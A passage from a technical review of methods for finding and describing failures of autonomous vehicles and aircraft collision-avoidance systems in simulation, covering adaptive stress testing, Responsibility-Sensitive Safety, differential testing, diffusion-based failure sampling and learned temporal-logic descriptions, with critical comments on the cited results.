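In 2019, Corso and colleagues ran a plain adaptive stress test on a scene with two cars and two pedestrians and kept the 25 best failures. In all 25, the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then walked up to the car. The car could not have prevented any of these failures, and an engineer who had seen one would learn nothing new from the other 24.

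The search returned blameless failures because its definition of failure counted any close approach. The repeats occur because AST looks for the single most likely failure, so with enough training, as Lipkis and Agogino point out, its best results are all minor variations of one run. Narrowing the definition of failure therefore doesn't stop the repeats, and a varied list of failures can still consist entirely of blameless ones.

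### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Corso and colleagues targeted collisions that were the car's fault by using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for deciding who is responsible for a crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed RSS as a mathematical model of safety that people can read and check. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* bases the rules on definitions of a safe distance, a dangerous situation and a proper response.

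The safe distance is the gap a car needs in order to stop in time. For a car behind another one travelling in the same direction, it is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The response time is ρ, and a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during it. After that, the rear car must brake at b or harder, while B is the hardest the front car can brake. A similar formula gives the safe distance sideways.

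A situation is dangerous when two road users are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The proper response depends on which gap became too short last. If it was the lengthwise gap, the car must brake at a rate of at least b after its response time. If it was the sideways gap, both road users must slow their sideways movement. Anyone who fails to respond properly is responsible for the crash.

Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero, because their simulated car reacts without delay, and required lengthwise braking b of 0.7g (about 6.9 m/s²). For a car travelling at v = 11.1 metres per second towards a pedestrian crossing its path, the safe distance is therefore the stopping distance, v²/(2b), or 9.0 metres. With their settings for sideways motion, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second is too close when the sideways distance is less than 2.0 metres.

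If the pedestrian is already within 2 metres of the car's path when the car comes within 9 metres, the car must brake hard. But if the car is already within 9 metres when the pedestrian comes too close sideways, the car only has to keep driving straight. At that distance it could not stop in time, though it could still slow down or swerve. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* also lists a rule that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, but Corso and colleagues used a subset of the rules that omits this one.

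If everyone follows the RSS rules, there should be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this for the lengthwise rules with a theorem prover. A pedestrian controlled by a search program does not follow the rules, so collisions still happen, and the rules then determine who is to blame.

### Counting only improper driving

RSS classifies the car's behaviour at every time step as proper or improper. Corso and colleagues call the improper share of a run f_imp, and define the new target as

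E_RSS = all collisions with f_imp > f_crit

where f_crit is a threshold that the tester chooses. This is a hard restriction on what counts as a failure. They also replaced the distance between car and pedestrian in the reward with f_imp, on the assumption that runs with more improper driving are more likely to end in a collision. Their printed formula subtracts 1,000 × f_imp from the score of a run that misses the target, which would reward good driving. That is probably a misprint, because their explanation implies the opposite sign.

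Even with the sign corrected, f_imp gives the search less guidance than distance does, because it is zero in every run that never becomes dangerous, whether the pedestrian passes five metres from the car or fifty.

The test used the same kind of crosswalk scene and hand-written driver as before, with one pedestrian. For each reward, the team used reinforcement learning to train a policy for choosing disturbances, then sampled 1,000 sequences from the policy and kept those that ended in a collision. Under the ordinary reward, the car did nothing improper in the most common collisions, and far fewer collisions were its fault. Under the RSS reward, the car drove improperly in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than 25% of the run.

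With the ordinary reward, the search finds a collision in which the car slows as the pedestrian approaches, and the pedestrian walks into its side. With the RSS reward, it finds one in which sensor noise makes the car fail to stop for a pedestrian who has walked out in front of it, and the car's behaviour is improper for the last quarter of the run. An engineer can address the second collision, for example by improving how the car filters its measurements.

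The experiment shows that the search can follow the rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules pick out the right collisions, because Corso and colleagues measured success by the same f_imp that they rewarded. They also appear to have used only one pair of policies, so the 1,000 samples don't show how much another round of training would change the outcome.

Who is to blame depends partly on the parameters. With a response time of half a second, the safe distance in the example rises from 9.0 to 15.5 metres, but the car doesn't have to brake during that half second. Halving the required braking to 0.35g raises the distance to 18 metres, so the car must start braking earlier but may brake more gently. Corso and colleagues chose values to approximate plausible accelerations, and warn that industrial users should choose theirs carefully because the values affect which failures the search finds.

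Whether a collision meets the threshold f_crit depends partly on how long the simulation runs. A car that ignores a pedestrian for the last half second behaves improperly for 25% of a two-second run but only 5% of a ten-second run. With f_crit at 0.1, starting the simulation eight seconds earlier would remove this collision from the target, even though the car made the same mistake. A threshold in seconds of improper driving would avoid this.

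### Replaying the crash with a careful driver

Another way to assign blame is to replace the tested car's driver with a competent one and see whether the crash still happens. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program called CARS, which steers another vehicle into conflict with the tested car. After a collision, CARS replays the other vehicle's movements exactly, but a reference driver controls the tested car's speed along its original path. If the reference driver avoids the collision, CARS attributes the original collision to the tested car.

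The standard comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which compares a car with a "careful and competent" human driver. Xiao and colleagues use three models of this driver: the regulation's Fuzzy Safety Model, which brakes harder as the risk grows; a Japanese model; and RSS. The tested cars used learned planners. The table gives the percentage of collisions each driver model would have avoided.

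| Traffic | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 |
| Chinese highways | 76.4 | 63.8 | 80.9 |
| German roundabouts | 57.5 | 52.0 | 70.7 |

On city streets, all three drivers avoided 73.8% of the collisions and none avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether a collision counts as avoidable depends on which driver the tester picks. Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting these disagreements, which is sensible because a single percentage would hide them.

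The comparison with other generators supports the argument that a collision count is a poor measure of a test. Under the Fuzzy Safety Model, the tested car was at fault in only 7.3% of the collisions generated by STRIVE and 44.8% of those generated by SafeSim. However, the reward that Xiao and colleagues give for CARS has no term for blame. It rewards closing in on the tested car and hitting it, and the replay comes afterwards. The high percentages for CARS therefore seem to come mostly from how the other vehicle approaches, not from optimising directly for blame.

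The reference drivers can brake but not steer, so a collision that a small swerve would have prevented counts as unavoidable. This partly explains the lower figures for roundabouts. All the road users were vehicles, so the results don't show how well the method would work at a crosswalk.

Some papers use simpler rules to assign fault. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) sorts collisions by type. A car that drives into something ahead is at fault, while a stationary car or one hit from behind is not. But contact with a pedestrian or cyclist always counts against the car. Taken literally, this means a parked car is at fault when a pedestrian walks into it, which is the kind of failure that Corso and colleagues wanted to exclude. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) instructs a language model not to write scenarios in which the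 tested car is hit from behind or head-on. This removes many blameless crashes, but it also removes head-on crashes that the tested car causes by drifting into the oncoming lane.

Being to blame for a failure is also not quite the same as having a flaw that can be fixed. Ghazal and colleagues count a collision as avoidable if the car had enough room to stop or move aside, but they call avoidability only weak evidence of a correctable weakness.

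### Comparing a new system with an old one

A tester who already has a working system can avoid defining blame altogether. If the older system survives an encounter in which the new one fails, the failure was probably avoidable. Differential adaptive stress testing, in which Lee and colleagues run the new system and a baseline in parallel, makes this difference the target. Both simulators receive the same random seeds, which tree search chooses to maximise a combined reward:

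- If the system under test fails, add a constant R_E. Otherwise, subtract its miss distance.
- If the baseline fails, subtract R_E. Otherwise, add its miss distance.
- At each step before the end, add the log-likelihood of the disturbances in both simulators.

The search therefore pushes one pair of aircraft together while keeping the other pair apart. It still allows runs in which both systems fail, but scores them lower.

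Lee and colleagues used the method to look for encounters in which a later prototype of ACAS X fails and the older TCAS does not. Neither system is a neural network. They ran 3,000 search iterations from each of 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each. In 28 of these 27,000 runs, only ACAS X had a near mid-air collision, and those 28 runs came from just 10 starting positions. With the roles reversed, the search found 39 runs in which only TCAS failed, from 22 starting positions.

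Lee and colleagues report 39% more failures for TCAS than for ACAS X. Counting the starting positions that led to failures is a better measure, because the ten best runs from one start are likely to be near copies of one another. TCAS failed from 22 starting positions and ACAS X from 10. It is just possible that this difference is due to chance, but it agrees with ordinary simulation, in which ACAS X lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54% relative to TCAS, depending on the set of encounters.

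The individual failures are more informative than the totals. In one, two aircraft approach each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X tells both pilots to level off, but they can't respond before the aircraft cross in altitude. It then strengthens its original advice, which brings them back together. TCAS issues no advice in the same encounter, and the aircraft pass safely. In two other examples, TCAS resolves the conflict because it alerts the pilots earlier.

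Such failures result from the tradeoff between intervening early and avoiding unnecessary alerts. On one large set of encounters, ACAS X issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS. All the encounters involved manoeuvres that are very rare in practice.

The comparison doesn't strictly prove that a failure was avoidable, because the shared seeds produce the same disturbances only while both systems behave the same way. Once the systems diverge, the simulated pilots may turn differently, so the baseline may survive partly through luck. The reward for the baseline's miss distance also competes with the reward for likelihood. If distances are in feet and unscaled, as the formula suggests, one more foot of baseline separation adds as much reward as making the run 2.7 times more likely. A tester could limit this effect by capping the distance term.

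Differential testing suits learned systems that developers retrain often. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) notes that new data or a changed network architecture can make behaviour worse in situations that nobody meant to affect. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) uses the same idea to separate the system's errors from errors in its environment. Neither comparison reveals a weakness that both systems share, so a search for differences steers away from a perception fault that a developer has copied from one version to the next.

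### Rewarding a failure for being different

To avoid repeated failures, Corso and colleagues replaced the constant reward for reaching a failure with a bonus for failures unlike those the search has already found.

Their measure compares paths. It cuts each path into the same number of consecutive segments, n, and takes the average position within each. If c₁ᵢ and c₂ᵢ are the average positions in segment i of two paths, the dissimilarity is the mean distance between them:

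D = (1/n) × Σ ‖c₁ᵢ − c₂ᵢ‖

The bonus for a new failure is γ times its average dissimilarity to the best failures so far, where γ sets how much variety counts relative to likelihood. A repeat still counts as a failure but gets a smaller bonus.

In the scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the cars approach a crosswalk one behind the other at 11.1 and 12.5 metres per second, and a pedestrian starts on each side of the road. A failure occurs when the leading car comes within half a metre of a pedestrian or of the car behind. Both searches ran tree search for the same number of iterations. Corso and colleagues sorted the results by type.

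| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| Leading car brakes too little and approaches a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Following car gets too close to the leading car | 0 | 6 |

The ten new failures are useful because both types may point to faults in the driving rule. They are also encouraging evidence for the measure, which uses only positions and no information about who was to blame. Still, 60% of the failures on the list are blameless. Corso and colleagues planned to combine this reward with the RSS rules, but tested the two only separately.

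Averaging dissimilarity over all past failures can give a repeat of a rare failure almost the same score as a new type. Suppose a search has found 24 failures of one type and one of another, five metres apart by this measure. An exact copy of the rarer one scores 4.8, while a completely new type five metres from both scores 5. Using the distance to the nearest past failure would give scores of 0 and 5 instead.

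### Sampling the whole distribution

A dissimilarity bonus spreads the search out, but the resulting list doesn't show how common each type of failure is. Another approach is to draw samples from the distribution of all failures, so that each type appears as often as it would among real failures. In symbols, the target is

p*(x) ∝ 1{f(x) fails} × p(x)

which keeps the natural likelihood p(x) of every failing sequence of disturbances and sets all others to zero. Ordinary simulation samples this distribution correctly if the tester throws away the safe runs, but rare failures make that very slow.

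Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train a diffusion model to do it faster. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data through many small corrections, and is best known for generating images. Here it generates sequences of disturbances. It also receives a number as input, the robustness that the resulting run should have. Training goes as follows:

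1. Draw sequences from the ordinary probability model, 10,000 in these experiments. Simulate them and calculate the robustness of each run.
2. Set a threshold that the lowest-scoring half of the runs fall below, and train the diffusion model on the sequences and their scores.
3. Generate 10,000 new sequences, with requested robustness values spread evenly between the threshold and failure.
4. Simulate the new sequences and add them to the collection. Lower the threshold so that half of the new runs fall below it, and retrain on all sequences that scored below the previous threshold.
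5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

Requesting only failures from the start would work badly because the model would have seen few examples near failure. The intermediate requests produce those examples. On a simple two-dimensional problem, training took an average of four rounds with the robustness input and eight without it.

Delecki and colleagues tested the method on that problem and four simulated systems: a balancing pendulum, a car at an intersection, a lunar lander and an F-16's ground collision avoidance system. All four had conventional controllers. The F-16 was the largest problem, with six noisy measurements at each of 200 time steps, so the method had to choose 1,200 numbers.

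The evaluation compared the generated runs with 1,000 real failures from ordinary simulation. Each real failure's neighbourhood extends from its path to its fifth-nearest neighbour. Coverage is the fraction of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated run, so it falls when the model misses part of the distribution. Density measures how strongly the generated runs concentrate where real failures are common, and can exceed 1. The failure rate is the share of generated runs that fail.

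| System | Method | Failure rate | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Lunar lander | AST | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy method | 0 | – | – |
| F-16 | Diffusion | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| F-16 | AST | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy method | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits bell-shaped distributions to the runs closest to failure. On the lander, 91% of AST's runs failed but covered only 3% of the real failures, which illustrates the problem of repeats. This is expected because AST looks for a single most likely run, so the comparison reflects a difference in purpose as much as in quality.

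The diffusion model trained on 100,000 simulations, while finding enough real failures for the comparison took two billion, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. The lander fails naturally about once in 1.8 million runs.

### Diffusion models at an intersection

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to varying starting conditions. A car with a conventional driving rule enters an intersection from the south while another vehicle arrives from one of the four roads. The disturbances are errors in the car's measurements of the other vehicle's position and velocity. The team trained a separate model for each of the four roads and compared these models with the cross-entropy method (CEM).

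| Other vehicle comes from | Failures in ordinary simulation | Diffusion: failures | Diffusion: coverage | CEM: failures | CEM: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% | 0.80 | 0% | – |
| North | 0.0757% | 0.48% | 0.90 | 1.30% | 0.48 |
| West | 0.00217% | 0.94% | 0.43 | 0.69% | 0.24 |
| East | 0.00925% | 1.60% | 0.78 | 1.38% | 0.38 |

The diffusion model had better coverage wherever a comparison was possible, but its failure rates varied much more. It made failures about 150,000 times more common than in ordinary simulation for the south road, but only about six times more common for the north road, after 90 hours of training. A tester interested only in the north road might do just as well with ordinary simulation. Wang and colleagues note that a model meant to cover many kinds of failure will produce more runs that end safely, which may explain why CEM had the higher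 failure rate for the north road.

Three of the four rates are far below the 67% and 69% that Delecki and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that the other vehicle also behaves randomly here, so the same measurement errors can cause a collision in one run but not in the next.

The sensor noise may be unrealistic. Its stated variance of 1/0.15 means typical errors of about 2.6 units, but a lane in the simulator is 0.04 units wide. Either the sensors are nearly useless or the figure uses a different scale. Wang and colleagues say they chose the noise to get a reasonable failure rate, so the failure rates in the table should not be read as estimates for a real car.

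A follow-up, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), cut the models' correction steps from 1,000 to one. Density and coverage stayed close to those of the original models for three of the four roads. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) addresses real systems that are expensive to test. Its method looks for failures on a cheap substitute, learns where the substitute's results differ from the real system's, and picks tests that are both realistic and varied. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and earlier methods in driving, robot manipulation and four-legged walking.

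None of this removes blameless failures. A perfect sample contains them in their natural proportion, and they are often the most common kind. In the toy simulator from earlier, the car would be at fault in only about one sample in 101. To sample from a particular failure class, the designer has to use the robustness of that class in training instead of a simple distance between vehicles.

### How probable is a learned failure mode?

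A set of generated failures shows which kinds are common relative to one another, but not how often the system fails overall. To estimate the overall failure probability, Lipkis and Agogino at NASA extended their method of resampling around a single failing run to a failure policy. This policy is a neural network that takes any state of the simulation and returns the disturbance most likely to lead to failure from there.

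In the resampling stage, the program draws a natural disturbance at each step and, with 95% probability, shifts it by the network's output. It weights each failing run by p(x)/q(x), where q now describes this altered sampling. The estimated probability of failure is the average weight over all runs, with safe runs counted as zero. Leaving the other 5% of disturbances unshifted prevents a few very large weights from dominating the estimate.

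The test case is an unsteered aircraft drifting towards a runway in gusty wind. A failure is a landing too far to the left or right of the centre line. The exact probability is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³, so ordinary simulation would need more than a trillion runs to produce one failure on average. With 25,000 training runs and ten million resampled ones, the estimate was 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low. Its standard deviation was 1.38 × 10⁻¹³, so the range within three standard deviations of the estimate includes zero. The estimate still has the right order of magnitude, which is a good result for an event this rare.

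The network learned both the left and the right failure. Summing the weights for each side separately would give a probability for each failure mode, which a designer needs to decide which to fix first. But a failure mode that the network has not learned adds almost nothing to the estimate, and the standard deviation does not reveal the omission. Lipkis and Agogino acknowledge that partly trained networks consistently give estimates that are too low.

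The network also returns only one disturbance for each state, so if two kinds of failure are possible from the same starting point, it learns the more likely one. Lipkis and Agogino prove that ideal training captures every failure mode that already contains some of the starting states. The proof doesn't cover the runway example, because every run starts well before the runway, so the evidence for success there comes from a single experiment.

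Lipkis and Agogino have since applied failure policies to ACAS sXu, a version of ACAS X for small drones, and produced failures in 97% of runs. This figure measures how reliably the network causes near-collisions, not how many kinds of near-collision it causes or how probable they are. A later version of their method replaces the weighting with another sampling method that avoids the unstable ratio p(x)/q(x).

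### What counts as a different failure?

These methods don't always measure difference the way a designer would. Trajectory dissimilarity compares positions at matching fractions of a run, so it ignores speed. A car that hits a pedestrian at 11 metres per second without braking and one that rolls into the same pedestrian at half that speed can have a dissimilarity of zero. A designer would consider these different failures, since impact speed affects how badly the pedestrian is hurt.

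The measure can also exaggerate the difference between two failures. Suppose one pedestrian walks up to a stopped car from three metres to its left, and another does the same from the right. If the comparison includes the pedestrians' paths, those paths are about three metres apart on average, even though a designer would call both cases the same failure.

Coverage has similar problems. In the south-road test, some of the failures that the diffusion model missed were runs in which the vehicles steered oddly after they had collided. These count as gaps in coverage, although what happens after the impact doesn't help explain the crash. A search can also miss every failure of a kind that makes up 1% of the total and lose only about one percentage point of coverage, even though that kind may matter most. Nor does high coverage imply that there are several kinds of failure. Delecki and colleagues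 found separate groups of disturbances only for the pendulum and the lander, so the F-16's coverage of 0.98 seems to describe variation within one broad group.

Xiao and colleagues measure variety by how hard the reference driver has to brake, in three grades from easy to hard. When they replaced the CARS generator with a simpler version, the share of collisions attributable to the tested car fell from 88.7% to 45.2%, and physically implausible movements rose from almost none to 27% of time steps. The variety score barely changed, from 0.798 to 0.797, so it could not have shown on its own that the simpler generator was worse.

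A better measure for a particular designer would compare the features they care about, such as whether the car braked, how fast it was going at impact and who entered whose path. Two runs would count as different only if they differed in one of these features. This would separate the fast and slow collisions and merge the left and right ones. But someone has to choose the features before the search, so a new kind of failure that differs only in some other way would look like a repeat.

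## Can a search write the readable description itself?

Corso and Kochenderfer have the search produce the description of a failure, so the features don't have to be chosen in advance. The tester supplies a failure set and a list of disturbances, and the program returns an STL formula about those disturbances such that runs satisfying it tend to fail. This reverses falsification, in which the tester writes the formula and the program looks for a run.

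### From a grammar to failing runs

The search builds its formulas from a grammar, a set of rules for combining symbols into valid expressions. The symbols stand for disturbances, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or another car's turn signal. A formula can compare these disturbances with numbers and require the comparisons to hold "always" or "eventually" within a time window. Because the symbols stand only for disturbances, every formula describes a cause and cannot include a response such as how hard the tested car brakes.

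Genetic programming then improves the formulas by a kind of breeding:

1. Generate 1,000 random formulas from the grammar.
2. For each one, sample disturbances that satisfy it, simulate the runs and calculate a cost.
3. Make a new generation from the cheapest formulas, by swapping parts between two of them or replacing a part with a random one.
4. Repeat for 30 generations and keep the cheapest formula.

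The objective value is low when the sampled runs fail and those failures are likely under the model of the environment. Both conditions are needed because the search could settle on an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment if likelihood were left out, and would return a description of ordinary traffic if failure were left out.

In step 2, the program turns the formula into constraints and samples disturbances that satisfy them, because waiting for ordinary simulation to satisfy a formula by chance would take far too long. Suppose a formula requires the oncoming car's acceleration to stay more than one standard deviation above average from 2 to 3 seconds. With steps of 0.2 seconds, the window contains six steps. If these are independent, only about one run in 60,000 qualifies. An "always" constrains every step in its window, while an "eventually" requires only one step to comply, so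 the sampler has to pick one. Disturbances that the formula leaves out keep their ordinary behaviour.

Thirty generations of 1,000 formulas require about 30,000 evaluations. Corso and Kochenderfer don't state how many runs each evaluation uses, so the total number of simulations could be many times higher. The number of runs also affects how far a tester can trust the winning formula. If 30,000 formulas each caused failure half the time and were tested on ten runs each, about 29 of them would fail all ten by luck. A tester should therefore measure the winning formula again on fresh runs. Soroka, Sinha and Lall (2024) point out that existing methods for learning temporal-logic rules from data give no assurance that the rule is correct, and they propose a method whose guarantee holds for a finite amount of data.

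### Results on a left turn and a crosswalk

Corso and Kochenderfer tested their hand-written driver on the left turn and at a crosswalk with a pedestrian. The baseline was importance sampling. The table gives the failure rate among sampled runs for three of the cases.

| Case | Runs sampled from the formula | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn, first case | 96.8% | 0.8% |
| Left turn, third case | 16.4% | 0.18% |
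| Crosswalk, first case | 100% | 13% |

Failures were about 120, 90 and 8 times more common with the formulas than with the baseline. Corso and Kochenderfer also report that the failures found with the formulas were more probable than the baseline's. But the rates don't account for the simulations used to find the formulas, and the baseline is weak because it finds a failure in fewer than one run in a hundred.

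In the third left-turn case, five out of six runs that matched the description ended safely. The description includes something that makes a crash much more common but leaves out part of what it takes to cause one.

A high failure rate doesn't make a failure common in traffic, because the situation in the formula may itself be rare. If φ is the formula, the overall probability of failure satisfies

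P_fail ≥ P(φ) × P(failure | φ)

Suppose one oncoming car in 1,000 signals a turn and then drives straight on, and 97% of these encounters end in a collision. This cause alone makes the total probability of failure at least 0.00097. Importance sampling estimates that total directly, but doesn't identify which situation the tester should fix.

### Which descriptions are useful?

The most useful formula is the one that showed that the tested car relied on another vehicle's turn signal. It constrains only that signal and lets everything else vary. An engineer can act on that, for example by making the car wait until the other vehicle has slowed down or begun to turn. The formula is also better evidence about the cause than a single recorded crash, because any of the hundreds of numbers in the recording might have mattered.

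The crosswalk formula that fixes the pedestrian's acceleration at two exact numbers is much less useful, because it describes practically a single path. The probability of drawing exactly those values from a continuous distribution is zero, so the bound above gives no information. The formula also doesn't establish that the real finding is "the pedestrian keeps walking at a nearly constant speed", though a reader may guess this because both numbers are close to zero.

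The preference for likely runs may produce such formulas, because it strongly rewards fixing numbers even when they don't matter. If accelerations follow a bell curve centred on zero, as in the earlier crosswalk tests, the most probable value at any step is zero. A formula that holds a value near zero then gains about 0.5 in log-likelihood per step in each direction, on average, over one that lets the value vary naturally. For two directions and 50 steps, the gain is about 50.

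Testers can check for this with little effort by widening each exact value into a range, or deleting one condition at a time, and seeing whether the sampled runs still fail. If the failure rate does not drop, the shorter or wider formula is the better description.

A recent method that works from the other end needs the same check. Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, start with a failing input and look for the smallest changes that make the system pass, then infer a readable rule from those changes. Their program, DeCaF, trains a model to predict passes and failures and uses it to suggest changes, but confirms each suggestion in the simulator. In their main example, a conventional automatic transmission lets the engine exceed 4,750 rpm within ten seconds. DeCaF infers that the system passes if three conditions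 hold:

- The throttle stays at or below 54.5 for the first 7 seconds.
- The brake stays at or above 212.3 from about 17 to 33 seconds.
- The throttle stays at or below 59.3 from about 36 to 42 seconds.

If the requirement covers only the first ten seconds, as it does in the standard benchmark, the rule's second and third conditions cannot affect the result because they concern events after the test ends. Ghazal and colleagues want changes that are minimal and necessary, but these two conditions would be unnecessary. Deleting them and rerunning the simulation would have shown this.

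### Choosing the target through the vocabulary

A designer can also use the grammar to specify a failure class without writing a formula. This is an inference from how the method works, and Corso and Kochenderfer did not test it. A designer who wants failures caused by faulty perception could allow only sensor errors in the grammar. The search would then return descriptions such as "the measured position is wrong by more than half a metre at some point in the first two seconds". A designer interested in misleading behaviour by other drivers could allow only those drivers' signals and lane positions.

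Restricting the vocabulary would only guide the search. Removing the pedestrian's movements prevents the search from producing a description that specifies a swerving pedestrian, but pedestrians in the simulation still swerve at the rate set by the probability model. Some sampled failures would therefore have causes outside the class. To exclude them, the designer would also have to limit the disturbances.

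A grammar that contains only disturbances can't express the system's conduct either. A designer who cares about conduct could first narrow the failure set, for instance to collisions in which the car drove improperly, and then let the search describe what causes them. Nobody has reported combining these two steps, but they affect different parts of the program, so there is no obvious obstacle to doing so.

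### Sorting failures that a search has already found

A tester with thousands of recorded runs can look for formulas that divide them into groups. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) do this with a grammar-based decision tree in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*. An ordinary decision tree applies a series of tests to single numbers, such as whether x is below 2. Each test in their tree is a temporal-logic formula.

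The program starts with all the runs and uses genetic programming to find the formula that best separates failures from safe runs. It splits the runs by whether they satisfy that formula, then repeats the process on each group until the group contains only failures or only safe runs, or the decision tree reaches its maximum depth. Each final group is a category, described by the formulas on the path to it and whether its runs satisfy each one. A simple translation table turns the formulas into English, such as "at some point, advisory is active and pilot is responding".

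Each candidate formula receives a score, which the search minimises:

f = w₁ × I + w₂ × N

I measures how mixed the two resulting groups are, N is the size of the formula, and the weights set how much accuracy the tester will give up for a shorter rule. For two labels, a group's impurity is 2q(1 − q), where q is its fraction of failures. The impurity is zero for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture.

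As printed, I adds the impurities of the two groups without weighting them by size, so it can favor a less informative formula. Suppose 863 of 10,000 runs are failures. A formula that isolates just two failures leaves almost everything unsorted and scores about 0.157. A formula that collects 800 of the failures in a group of 1,000 is far more informative but scores 0.334, which is worse. With weights for group size, the scores would be 0.157 and 0.045, and the second formula would score better. The weights may be missing only from the published formula, but if the program omitted them too, that could explain why one of the categories below contains only two encounters.

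The data came from stress tests of an ACAS X prototype and covered 10,000 encounters between two aircraft, 863 of which ended in a near mid-air collision. Each record had 77 quantities, measured once a second for 50 seconds. These included the pilots' commands and the system's advice, so the formulas could describe what the pilots and the system did as well as what caused the near collisions.

Over 20 random divisions into training and test data, the trees averaged 95.9% accuracy. Always answering "no collision" would score 91.4%, so the F1 score is more informative. It combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases the method catches. Averaged over both classes, it was 0.878, against 0.804 for an ordinary decision tree and 0.613 for a random forest, which combines many trees. Temporal formulas help because they can recognise an event whenever it occurs, whereas the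 ordinary tree looks at fixed moments. The gap was larger on recordings of Australian sign language, where people sign at different speeds. The new trees scored 0.987 on these recordings, and the ordinary tree scored 0.709.

One of the trees produced 16 categories, six of them made up of near collisions. Lee and colleagues describe three:

- One aircraft suddenly climbs or descends into the other's path, five seconds before the near collision in their example. They doubt that any reasonable system could prevent this.
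- The aircraft cross in altitude early on and seem to be separating, so the system gives no advice. They then turn back towards each other.
- The aircraft cross in altitude during a pilot's reaction delay, a timing problem that the ACAS X validation team also found when sorting failures by hand.

These categories make the distinction a designer needs, between a failure that isn't the system's fault and two that involve its timing. However, that distinction came from people who know aviation and could judge what is preventable, not from the tree. The paper explains the categories with plots and prose but doesn't print their formulas. A tree selects whatever predicts a collision, which can be either a cause or a consequence of the problem. If the grammar includes the distance between the aircraft, for example, "the distance becomes very small" predicts a collision very well but doesn't explain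 it.

The designer can prevent some of this through the grammar. Lee and colleagues grouped the quantities by physical type so that the program would compare headings with angles from −180 to 180 degrees, and vertical rates with values from −80 to 80 feet per second. This is evidence that engineers can tailor a grammar to an application, though they did it to get sensible formulas rather than to target a failure class.

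Short rules can still add up to a long description. The ACAS X rules averaged 5.4 symbols, but a category four levels down combines four of them, or about 22 symbols. Volunteers in the experiment by Siu and colleagues often misjudged descriptions in that length range. Other teams limit the number of rules instead. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* allows at most 30 rules to explain where two versions of a system behave differently, though 30 is still a lot for one person to check. Two reasons for the limit are that accuracy peaked at about that number and that people can take in only so many rules.

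Formulas learned from old failures can also be used to monitor a running system. *Learning What to Monitor* (2024) uses genetic programming to add new properties to a monitor as failure records accumulate. Its formulas refer only to the past, so the monitor can evaluate them without waiting for future events.

### Finding the drivers who match a description

The designer can also write the structure of a formula and leave a program to fill in its numbers. DeCastro, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Policies from Formally‑Specified Temporal Properties*, use such templates, called parametric STL, to control the traffic around a tested car. The learned component is another driver, a neural network trained on the Argoverse collection of real driving data. Two numbers set its driving style, but their meaning isn't known in advance.

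In the test scene, this driver is in front and the tested car follows. The designer writes two templates:

- **Severe:** at some point the gap is at most c₁, at some point the front car is slower than the rear car by a set amount, and at some point the front car brakes harder than a set rate.
- **Benign:** the gap, the relative speed and the front car's acceleration always stay above their own limits.

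The program first finds limits that suit the recorded driving. It then learns a new pair of style numbers, the first of which moves the driver steadily from benign to severe. A tester can get harder traffic by adjusting that one number instead of trying combinations at random. With another template, DeCastro and colleagues added a second control, which separates benign driving by whether the front car ever accelerates beyond a learned limit.

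A readable template can still have learned limits that make little sense. "Severe" requires the gap to be at most 91.36 at some point. If the unit is metres, as seems likely, that includes most cars following each other on a road. "Benign" requires the gap to stay above −3.75, so the rear car could pass through the front car and still count as benign. The ranges for relative speed also overlap, since "severe" starts when the front car is 2.31 slower than the rear car and "benign" extends to 10.63 slower. Only acceleration separates the classes. "Severe" requires the driver to brake at 3.08 or harder at some point, while "benign" requires the driver to accelerate by at least 0.198 throughout.

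A designer who read only the words would believe that all three conditions had some effect. Setting sensible bounds on the limits before training would help, but would worsen the fit to the data. DeCastro and colleagues support their method with plots showing that the resulting behaviour changes smoothly along the dial, but they don't measure whether severe drivers made a tested system fail more often.

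### Turning one failure into a family

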